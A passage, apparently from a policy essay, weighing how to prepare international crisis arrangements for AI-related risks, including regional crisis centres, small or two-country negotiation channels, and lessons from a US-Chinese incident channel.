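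Countries left out of the preparation may have rules imposed on them, as poorer countries did after 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues want regional crisis centres, shared laboratories for investigating incidents, and a larger role for middle-sized powers that can host talks or control supplies. However, McDonnell advises keeping the number of negotiating countries small, and Elmgren and Koh want a channel with only two members at first. A two-country channel is quicker to set up, but it would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. The members could partly fix this with little effort by promising to pass warnings on to any country in danger.

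The last objection is that this preparation takes effort away from what is possible now. Whittlestone answers that advocates should do three things at once: try to raise political interest, work on measures that also serve governments' other goals, and prepare for a time when interest rises. She thinks no single organisation could manage all three, but several could divide the work. The objection applies less to crisis preparation, because even a government with no interest in extreme risks wants to survive a large cyberattack.

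Still, preparation can focus too heavily on catastrophes. The US-Chinese incident channel followed a series of mostly minor accidents, and anyone who had prepared only for a catastrophe would have had little to offer the officials who now have to make the channel work.
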